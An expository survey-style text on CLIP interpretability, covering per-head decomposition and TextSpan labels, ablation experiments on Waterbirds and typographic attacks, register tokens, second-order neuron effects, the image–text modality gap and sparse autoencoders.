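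Every term has as many numbers as a text vector, so we can compute the dot product of the two. Suppose three heads contribute (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, −1), and the text vector is (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are 2.0, 2.4 and −0.2. They add up to 4.2, which is also the dot product of the text vector with the whole image vector, (3, 3). The third head slightly lowers the score for this text.

The layer normalisation before the projection does not fit this scheme, because it rescales the class token by an amount that depends on the token itself. Gandelsman and colleagues record this amount for each image and treat it as part of P. The sum is then exact for that image, but it does not account for how changing one term would also change the scale of the others.

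### The last four attention layers

A component's direct effect is the term it adds to the image vector. To find out which direct effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy. This keeps anything a component adds equally to every image and removes only what varies between images. They used models trained on LAION-2B from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP.

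| Model | Unchanged | All direct MLP effects averaged | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

Averaging out the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. Accuracy fell sharply only when the last four were averaged out too. In ViT-L/14, these four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads, few enough for a person to examine one by one.

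MLP blocks can still be important despite the small numbers measured for them. This experiment changed only their direct path to the image vector, while later layers still received the real MLP outputs. An MLP block in the middle of the network can be essential for preparing the patch vectors that late attention heads copy from.

### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan, the labelling algorithm in the same paper, looks for sentences that account for how a head's output changes from image to image. For K images with head outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and average $\bar c$, a set of sentences T explains the variance

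$$V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{Proj}_{T}(c_k-\bar c)\right\|^{2}$$

where Proj keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the sentences' text vectors can express. Checking every possible set of sentences would take far too long, so TextSpan picks them one at a time.

1. Run the images through CLIP and record the head's contribution to each image vector.
2. Run a pool of candidate sentences through the text encoder. From each text vector, keep only the part that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
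3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every head output. Select the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Remove this sentence's direction from all the head outputs and all the other sentences.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the list is long enough.

If a sentence scores equally high for every image, its scores have no variance, so TextSpan does not select it. Step 4 stops the algorithm from filling the list with near-copies of its first choice.

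These are the top sentences for some heads in ViT-L/14, whose last four layers are numbered 20 to 23. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the one-word labels after reading the sentences.

| Head | Label | Top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop" |
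| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Locations | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

The labels of some heads fit other evidence. When the researchers searched for similar images using only the colour head's output, a picture of a black-and-white object brought up other black-and-white objects. With a counting head, a picture of two things brought up other pictures of two things. In another location head, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most of the score for the sentence about a photo taken in Paris. Despite having a counting head, CLIP did only slightly better than guessing when OpenAI tested it on counting.

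Gandelsman and colleagues also checked how much of CLIP's accuracy the sentences preserve. They reduced each late head's output to the part that 60 sentences could express and averaged out everything else. ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77% on ImageNet. The number of sentences partly explains this accuracy. Each head works with 64 numbers internally (1,024 divided by 16), so its output can vary in at most 64 directions, and 60 sentences can cover nearly all of them. More informatively, the written sentences preserved more accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

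### How far to trust the labels

TextSpan can only select from the sentences it is given. The main pool had 3,498, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT. After seeing early results, they asked for more sentences of certain kinds, including colours and letters. These additions make it easier to describe a colour head precisely, but the pool now partly reflects what the researchers had already noticed. If a head responds to something the pool doesn't cover, TextSpan still returns a list of sentences, but they don't describe the head well. The modality gap also complicates comparisons between head outputs and text.

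TextSpan can miss the best set of 60 sentences because it chooses them one at a time, and the best first choice may not belong to that set. It also compares dot products without adjusting for the length of the text vectors after step 2. It can therefore choose a sentence partly because more of that sentence's vector lies in the head's output space, even if another sentence's direction explains more of the variance.

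Many heads have no obvious theme. TextSpan's list for layer 21, head 3 contains sentences about a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra, a sports challenge and the Namib Desert. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no single role, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that the head may have a clear role only in combination with others, but TextSpan's results don't show which explanation is correct.

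Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, compared the labels of attention heads across six models. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers and had ChatGPT name the common theme of each head's sentences, using five hand-labelled examples. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a label. Their association score is the fraction of heads for which a person judged that at least three sentences fit the label.

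| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that the larger models are easier to interpret because their heads are less entangled. The evidence is stronger for the OpenCLIP models than for OpenAI's, whose association scores barely differ between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. A shared label is not necessarily a sign of confusion. In the ViT-L/14 that Gandelsman and colleagues studied, heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 both have lists of mostly colours, but one list includes yellow, orange and pink, while the other has mainly greys and sepia.

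A label could fit its sentences well and still reveal little about how much CLIP depends on the head. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tested this by setting the attention weights of selected heads to zero. They called a head consistent if three language models agreed that all five of its top sentences matched its label, and inconsistent if at most one did. These are some of their results, in per cent:

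| Model and test images | Unchanged | Consistent heads removed | Inconsistent heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| LAION ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 78.9 | 75.4 |
| LAION ViT-L/14, Oxford Pets | 54.1 | 56.1 | 57.2 |

Removing consistent heads usually did more damage than removing inconsistent heads or the same number of randomly chosen heads. In the third row, however, the inconsistent heads mattered more, and in the fourth, accuracy rose whichever group the researchers removed. The larger models also lost less, perhaps because they spread the same information over more heads. So a coherent label is some evidence that a head matters, but not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

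### Removing heads tied to the background

If a label is right, removing the head should take away the property it names. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to judge the bird by its background, so it often mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird. The researchers picked out the heads whose sentences described geographical locations or kinds of places, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. No retraining was involved. The accuracy of ViT-L/14 changed as follows:

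| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Accuracy for the worst group rose from 48% to 73%, with almost no loss elsewhere. As a control, the researchers removed ten random heads in each of five trials. The best trial reached 57.7% for the worst group, so some of the gain may be unrelated to location, but most of it seems to depend on which heads they chose.

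The other models benefited less. In ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, only about five points above the best random trial. In ViT-H/14, it rose from 37.2% to 43.3%, while accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. The method may work better in ViT-L/14 because a person has to read the labels to choose the heads, and that model's labels are clear.

What the removed heads encode is also somewhat uncertain. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that some parts of CLIP represent the association between a background and a type of bird, rather than the background alone. For these parts, patches showing the bird and patches showing its surroundings both matter. TextSpan's sentences do not show whether a "location" head represents the background alone or this association.

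*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) studied controls for ablation experiments in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. It recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads and with others from the same layer, on data not used to choose them. Five heads passed this test for a copying task, but the evidence that they were specific to that task was not robust. The Waterbirds experiment had a random control, but a control matched by layer would be stricter.

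### Removing heads that carry written text

Typographic attacks are a more demanding test because the added word and the object point to different answers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for where information about written words enters the class token. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word written on the image. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, exceeding 99% by the last layer. Attention blocks produced these increases, while MLP blocks tended to lower both accuracies.

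To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs. They ranked the heads by the share of the class token's attention to patches that fell on the patches with text. Starting from the top of the ranking, they switched off each head in turn by removing only what it adds to the class token, and kept it off only if this improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. The heads they selected made up at most about a tenth of the total.

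Across five OpenCLIP models, Dyslexify raised accuracy on ImageNet images with added words by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the same classes without the words fell by less than one point. Accuracy also rose on real photographs, by 9 to 31 points on the labelled objects that Materzyńska and colleagues had photographed. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token for the text encoder, did better on those photographs with ViT-L, scoring 82.8% against Dyslexify's 60.6%. On RTA-100, a larger collection of attacks, Dyslexify scored 71.0% and Defense-Prefix 62.2%.

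Hufe and colleagues have stronger causal evidence than these accuracy gains. They changed how the heads divided their attention between the class token and the patches, rather than deleting the heads. The more attention the heads gave to the patches, the more effective the attacks were. Even without intervention, one head in the smallest model seems to give more attention to patches when an image contains text. It did the same for some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

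High attention to text is an imperfect way to find these heads, because a head can attend to a patch without passing on anything about the word. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* instead scores each head by what its output represents, using a dictionary of features learned separately for that head. Averaged over five models, its two ways of choosing heads reached 76% and 82% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, compared with 64% for Dyslexify. On PAINT, another set of objects with misleading notes, all three methods were within a percentage point of each other.

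The same work measured how well such scores predict a head's causal effect, meaning how much accuracy CLIP regains on attacked images when only that head is suppressed. The best score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with this effect in ViT-B/16 (1 would be a perfect ranking), but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letter shapes produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words, with a correlation of 0.98, so these heads may detect the look of writing more than readable words. They also partly overlapped in that model with heads that respond to any border around the picture.

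Hufe and colleagues point out that their method protects only the class token. The patch vectors still contain information about the text, so a system that reads these vectors directly may remain vulnerable.

### From heads to image patches

Grouping the terms by position instead of by head shows where in the image a score comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues took the dot product of each patch's total contribution with the vector for a text such as "An image of a dog", which gives a map of scores. They subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes to remove patterns common to every text, then marked the patches above a threshold as the object. This method leaves out the class token's attention to itself, but that omission reduces accuracy only slightly. ViT-L/14 still reached 73.87% on ImageNet when that contribution and the MLP effects were replaced with their averages.

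This turns CLIP into a segmentation method with no extra training. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines, it classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background. GradCAM, the best earlier explanation method in the comparison, reached 70.3%. The new method also scored 54.5% for overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method on that measure.

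By the last four layers, each position has already received information from the rest of the image through earlier attention layers, so a patch's contribution may not describe what is visible in that patch. The clearest examples are patches whose vectors become unusually long.

### Register tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described these outliers in several kinds of vision transformer, including CLIP-style models. They tend to occur in uniform areas such as a plain background. Their vectors lose much of the information about their own patch and instead hold information about the whole image. The class token gives them a lot of attention, so attention maps show bright spots in featureless parts of the image. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the network was using dispensable patches as storage. When they trained new models with a few extra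 input vectors, called register tokens, that correspond to no part of the image, the outliers disappeared from the patches.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons, which they called register neurons. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers first appear after the MLP block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at outlier positions, and the same neurons were active at every such position.

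To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, they took each neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

The same method can move the outliers out of the image patches entirely. Jiang and colleagues added an extra vector of zeros to the input and moved the outlier activations into it, which gives an existing model a register without retraining. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. When they instead switched the neurons off in ViT-B/16, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the network needs the outliers somewhere.

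Cleaner attention maps brought mixed benefits. Using OpenCLIP's cleaner maps to outline objects raised region overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. In finding objects without labels, registers helped DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, by more than 16 points on each of three datasets but made almost no difference to OpenCLIP.

Jiang and colleagues also used the loss of local information to block typographic attacks. They located the text in the image with a separate detector and moved the outliers onto it. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text itself.

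The position of an outlier in a patch map means very little. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) compared the area shared by two crops of the same image, offset by one patch. The pixels in that area were identical, but the outliers often appeared in different places. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, attention to outliers moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between the crops, compared with 2.5 for attention to other patches.

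The share of vectors that count as outliers depends on the definition. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed length as the cutoff for OpenCLIP, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model. Under the percentage rule, every model has outliers, even if its longest vectors are not much longer than the rest.

### The second-order effects of neurons

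Register neurons have a large influence on CLIP even though MLP blocks contribute little to the image vector directly. The decomposition into direct effects misses this indirect influence. Changing a neuron's activation and running the rest of the network can reveal indirect effects on the image vector, but it can also underestimate the neuron's importance, because many neurons encode overlapping information and later layers can partly compensate for a missing one.

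In their 2024 follow-up, Gandelsman and colleagues took a middle course. They calculated what a neuron contributes to the image vector through the later attention heads, while leaving everything else as it was. For neuron n in layer l, this second-order effect is

$$\phi_n^l=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right)$$

where $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position i and $w^{l,n}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, per unit of activation. The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. It is large when the neuron is active at a position to which a later head attends. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the model's weights and gives the direction in which that head moves the image vector.

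In layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the activations themselves with their averages, and letting later layers adjust, left it at 52.3%. The 52.3% figure measures how well the network performs without those neurons. The other figure is lower because it measures how much of the normal computation passes through them, without letting later layers compensate.

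Neurons with strong second-order effects sit just before the attention layers with strong direct effects. In ViT-B/32, whose 12 layers are numbered from 0, these neurons are concentrated in layers 8 to 10, and the attention layers with the strongest direct effects are 9 to 11. This supports the idea that late MLP blocks prepare information for the attention heads to collect.

Replacing each neuron's effect with one fixed direction, scaled to suit the image, barely changed accuracy, even though a neuron could in principle push the image vector in a different direction through each head. A neuron can therefore be described with text, much as TextSpan describes a head, by approximating its direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. With 128 texts per neuron, CLIP came close to its original accuracy. Needing that many texts fits the earlier finding that these neurons respond to several unrelated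 things.

The neurons also improved segmentation slightly. In ViT-B/32, averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons most closely aligned with a class name classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the method based on attention heads. The neuron maps covered more of each object, while the head maps tended to highlight its most distinctive parts.

The formula ignores the effects of neurons on one another. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses neurons that change where later heads attend. These include register neurons, which create outliers that attract the class token's attention. Text descriptions would not help find register neurons either, because their activity marks a place to store information rather than anything visible in the image.

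## Why do CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie apart?

CLIP's training allows a modality gap between image vectors and text vectors because it only requires true pairs to score higher than mismatched ones. Contrastive training can also create the gap at the low temperature CLIP reached. Differences between the two encoders before training add to it. The gap matters for interpretability because researchers often use text vectors to name directions found in image vectors.

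### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the difference between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the normalised vectors of the i-th image and its caption. For 5,000 pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the length of Δ was 0.82. For scale, two vectors of length one at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart. Liang and colleagues also found gaps in contrastive models of videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

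If image and text vectors are widely spread, they can overlap even when their means differ, so researchers also train a linear classifier to tell them apart. An accuracy of 100% means complete separation, and 50% is no better than chance. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that two of the embedding's coordinates are enough to separate CLIP's image vectors from its text vectors perfectly.

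The gap also lies almost entirely along one direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, pooled image and text vectors and found the direction in which they vary most. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, including CLIP and SigLIP models, this direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean.

### Narrow cones at the start of training

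Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the encoders' random starting weights. A deep network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, so their vectors point in similar directions. Pairs of outputs from an untrained ResNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise. The non-linear functions between layers seem to cause this, because simple networks without them showed little of the effect.

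The direction of the cone depends on the starting weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times and gave it the same data, they got 25 distinct cones. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so the image and text vectors are already apart before training begins.

To find out why training does not bring the image and text vectors together, the researchers took the finished model, subtracted a multiple of Δ from every image vector, added the same multiple to every text vector, rescaled all the vectors to length one, and computed the loss again. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the two sets moved closer together. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

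We should partly expect a minimum at the original distance, since training had already fitted the vectors to that arrangement. Liang and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning CLIP at six temperatures. The higher the temperature, the smaller the resulting gap. They also trained two models from scratch at a temperature of 0.01. One started with ordinary random weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which left a gap of 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. So the separation between the starting cones affects the size of the final gap, but a large gap can form without it.

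### A gap between two image encoders

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the contrastive loss itself causes the separation. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, moved its vectors onto the first encoder's, and then trained the pair on 2,048 photographs, each matched to itself. This setup removed the difference between images and text, the separate cones and mismatched pairs as possible causes.

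After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss was close to zero, yet a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' vectors apart with 100% accuracy. Fahim and colleagues propose calling this a "contrastive gap". However, the distance between the two sets' means was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 in CLIP, so the experiment explains why a gap can exist better than why CLIP's is so large.

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting weights in both encoders and got nearly the same distance, 0.058. They then randomly cropped the second copy of the photograph half the time, so the two encoders often received different information. The distance rose to 0.265. They argue that captions have a similar effect, because a caption leaves out most of what an image shows and the image encoder has no information about which parts the caption will mention. This limits how closely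 the encoders can match true pairs, and training can then lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart.

Their experiments with real captions support this. They trained three CLIP models on about nine million image-text pairs, one with the full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. The gap was smaller when the captions were more complete.

### Why the loss tolerates a gap, and sometimes favours one

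Suppose, with invented numbers, that every image vector has the coordinate +0.4 on one shared axis and every text vector has −0.4. If the other coordinates stayed the same, this gap would lower every image-text cosine by 0.16, because 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16. The softmax cancels a shift that is the same for every pair, so the loss would not change.

The other coordinates cannot stay the same, however, because each vector must still have length one. They shrink to a combined length of √(1 − 0.16), or about 0.92. If c is the cosine between an image and a text without the shared axis, the new cosine is

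$$0.84\,c-0.16$$

The factor of 0.84 does not cancel. It reduces every difference between captions by 16%, as if the multiplier had fallen from 100 to 84. Here is the effect for one image and two captions at a multiplier of 100:

| | Without the gap | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with caption A | 0.60 | 0.344 |
| Cosine with caption B | 0.55 | 0.302 |
| Loss if A is the true caption | 0.007 | 0.015 |
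| Loss if B is the true caption | 5.01 | 4.21 |

The gap raises the loss slightly when the model ranks the true caption first, but lowers it by much more when the model ranks the wrong caption first. With these numbers, one such mistake for every 90 correct answers would be enough for the gap to reduce the average loss.

SigLIP has no softmax to cancel the common shift, but its trained bias can offset it.

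### Low temperature and imperfect matches

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, published in July 2026, make a general argument along these lines. When the temperature τ is very low, the loss for an image is approximately

$$L_i\approx\frac{\max_j s_{ij}-s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where $s_{ii}$ is its cosine with the true caption and $\max_j s_{ij}$ is its highest cosine with any caption. This is zero if the true caption comes first. If the model cannot avoid some mistakes, it can still reduce their cost by moving all the cosines closer together without changing their order. A tight cluster of text vectors at some distance from the images has this effect.

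One experiment tested the effect of temperature using handwritten digits and two image encoders with identical starting weights. Each encoder received a differently rotated, cropped and noisy version of the same digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' mean vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a classifier always identified which encoder a vector came from. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and at higher temperatures the classifier did no better than chance.

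The starting cones are therefore probably not the main cause. The best-supported explanation is that contrastive training at a low temperature produces the gap when pairs match imperfectly, and that separate cones at the start make it larger. Mager and colleagues present the gap as a failure of the loss rather than a result of the data, but their argument assumes unavoidable mistakes, and their paired digits were not identical. Fahim and colleagues got a much smaller gap from identical photographs, also at a low temperature, which is consistent with imperfect matching being important. The two experiments used different images and networks, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

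The theory is also incomplete, because the benefit of closer cosines does not explain why the two sets separate instead of crowding together. In the illustration, giving images and texts the same coordinate of +0.4 would reduce the differences between captions just as much, and the softmax would cancel the 0.16 this adds to every cosine. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, give more weight to the start of training. They prove that if the two sets begin as tight, distant clusters, training first removes the variation along the line between them. Under a further condition that holds approximately late in training, it then aligns everything else without changing the distance along that line. This explains why an existing gap persists, but not why one forms between encoders that start out identical.

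### What the gap means for text labels

In the illustration, the text vector for "dog" has −0.4 on the shared axis, while the image vector for every photograph of a dog has +0.4. Adding the text vector to an image vector would add some information about dogs, but would also move the image vector towards the text region. The text vector therefore differs from the direction in which image vectors change when a dog appears. Subtracting the average text vector from it removes the −0.4 and gives a better estimate of that direction.

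Even then, the match is only partial. Schrodi and colleagues computed a text direction for each of a set of objects and attributes by averaging the vectors of all phrases containing the word and subtracting the overall text average. They computed image directions the same way from labelled photographs. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the cosine between the text and image directions for the same concept was about 0.39 on average. In a space of 512 dimensions, unrelated directions would have a cosine near 0, and identical directions would have a cosine of 1.

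Many interpretability methods therefore centre the data, subtracting the image average from image vectors and the text average from text vectors:

$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\|x-\mu_{\text{img}}\|},\qquad \tilde y=\frac{y-\mu_{\text{txt}}}{\|y-\mu_{\text{txt}}\|}$$

For example, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes the text average over 13,000 common caption words and the image average over the dataset under study. The choice of dataset matters because subtracting an average over satellite photographs also removes whatever those photographs have in common. TextSpan takes similar steps before it labels an attention head.

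Without such steps, the gap can change which label scores highest, because texts have different coordinates on the shared axis. If the coordinates were all the same, they would lower every text's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose two candidate labels have coordinates of −0.35 and −0.45, and the image-side vector has +0.4. The axis then contributes −0.14 to the first label's score and −0.18 to the second's, so the first gains 0.04 over the second for reasons that may have nothing to do with what the image shows.

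To measure how much this matters for zero-shot classification, Sharma and Saxena removed the images' average coordinate on the gap direction and left the class texts unchanged. This changed 27% of the predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. The differences between the class texts along this direction had therefore been helping some predictions and harming others.

Centring doesn't always make a text label reliable. After Sharma and Saxena centred both sets, images and texts remained distinguishable in 21 of the 23 combinations they tested. The two sets are also organised differently. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours among the image averages and again among the text averages. On CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet, the rankings agreed about as well as random orderings would. Their measure gives distant neighbours as much weight as close ones,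 so the nearest few may still agree. Subtracting an average can't repair differences in how the two sets are organised.

A label is also likely to mislead when a direction represents something captions seldom mention, such as a type of camera blur. The labelling method still returns the closest text, which may name an object that often appears in blurred photographs. Similarly, the words that most activate a learned feature name it accurately only if the feature responds to the same concept in images and text, a condition Qin and colleagues state for their own labels. Looking at the images that most activate a direction is a way to check its label without relying on the text encoder.

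Text labels are safer when used to compare candidate descriptions of the same image, because CLIP was trained to make that comparison. A raw cosine of 0.25 between an image and a phrase means little by itself, and it is not comparable to a cosine between two images or two phrases.

### Does closing the gap help?

The effect of closing the gap depends on the task and the method. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors by various amounts and reported the best result for each dataset. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images with a smaller gap, and from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 with a larger one. A larger gap also slightly reduced how often CLIP assigned crime-related or non-human labels to photographs of people.

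Comparing existing models is not very informative either. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but other factors, such as model size, were more strongly associated with performance. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller gap usually went with better performance, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

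Sharma and Saxena tested several ways of removing the gap from trained models. Centring both sets of vectors raised average classification accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Deleting the gap direction and rescaling the vectors to length one lowered it by 9.1 points, because the rescaling changes each vector by a different amount. Both operations harmed ordinary retrieval, in which a text query searches only images or an image query searches only texts, to degrees ranging from slight to substantial.

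Both helped when images and texts were in the same collection. An unmodified model ranks almost every text above every image for a text query, whatever the images show. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) also reports large improvements from subtracting the two averages in this setting.

Chowers and colleagues moved the text vectors towards the image vectors in a direction along which the texts do not vary. This left the ranking of texts unchanged, so accuracy stayed the same, but predictions changed less often when the researchers added noise to the vectors or stored them with lower precision.

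Further training to close the gap has had mixed results. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on COCO with the standard loss at different temperatures. They also tried a modified loss that swaps the image and text vectors in some pairs before computing the table of cosines, so some mismatched pairs consist of two images or two texts. A gap raises the cosines of these pairs and lowers those of true pairs, so the common shift no longer cancels.

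| Fine-tuning | Distance between means | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Modified loss, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Modified loss, 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Swapping 1% of pairs removed most of the gap and slightly improved ImageNet accuracy, but removing more of the gap lowered accuracy. The improvement may not come entirely from the smaller gap, since the modified loss also started from a temperature of 0.02 instead of 0.01. Raising the temperature closed the gap almost completely but made the model much worse at telling similar things apart.

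Fahim and colleagues reported better zero-shot accuracy after adding loss terms that spread the vectors out and pull matching image-text pairs together. But they had replaced CLIP's final projection with a smaller, randomly initialised one, and the 128-dimensional baseline reached only 13% accuracy on ImageNet. When Mager and colleagues added the same kinds of terms while fine-tuning the full model, ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.9% to 43.6%.

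Partly closing the gap also worked best in some medical tasks. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) shifted image and text vectors toward each other by different amounts, then trained linear classifiers on the combined vectors. Moderate shifts improved results across their medical and everyday datasets, but closing the gap fully sometimes reduced the gain, particularly when medical models classified photographs of the retina.

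## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts CLIP uses?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. SAEs have found thousands of features in CLIP whose most activating images look alike, and changing some of these features changes CLIP's output in the expected way. The evidence that CLIP normally uses these features is weaker. A feature may look coherent in its top images yet activate unpredictably on others, and even a predictable feature may have little influence on CLIP's output. Coherence, predictability and use by the model therefore need separate tests.

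### Superposition

Many of CLIP's neurons are polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons and letting these directions overlap. This explanation relies on the linear representation hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions and combine them by addition.

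A layer with only two neurons can represent three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart, such as A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts affect the first neuron, so it looks polysemantic. But if A occurs alone, the dot products of the layer's vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only A's is positive. If all three concepts occur equally strongly, they cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together.

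In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write that the hypothesis requires a dictionary to have many more directions than the activation has numbers, little overlap between directions, and few directions active at a time. They point out that a dictionary can meet these conditions without its directions matching any concepts that people recognise.

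### How an SAE splits up a vector

Zaigrajew and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, write a standard SAE as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

where x is an activation from CLIP, such as the class token after a certain layer. The encoder computes z, which has one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The two b terms on x are the same learned offset. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

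$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large total activation, and λ sets its strength.

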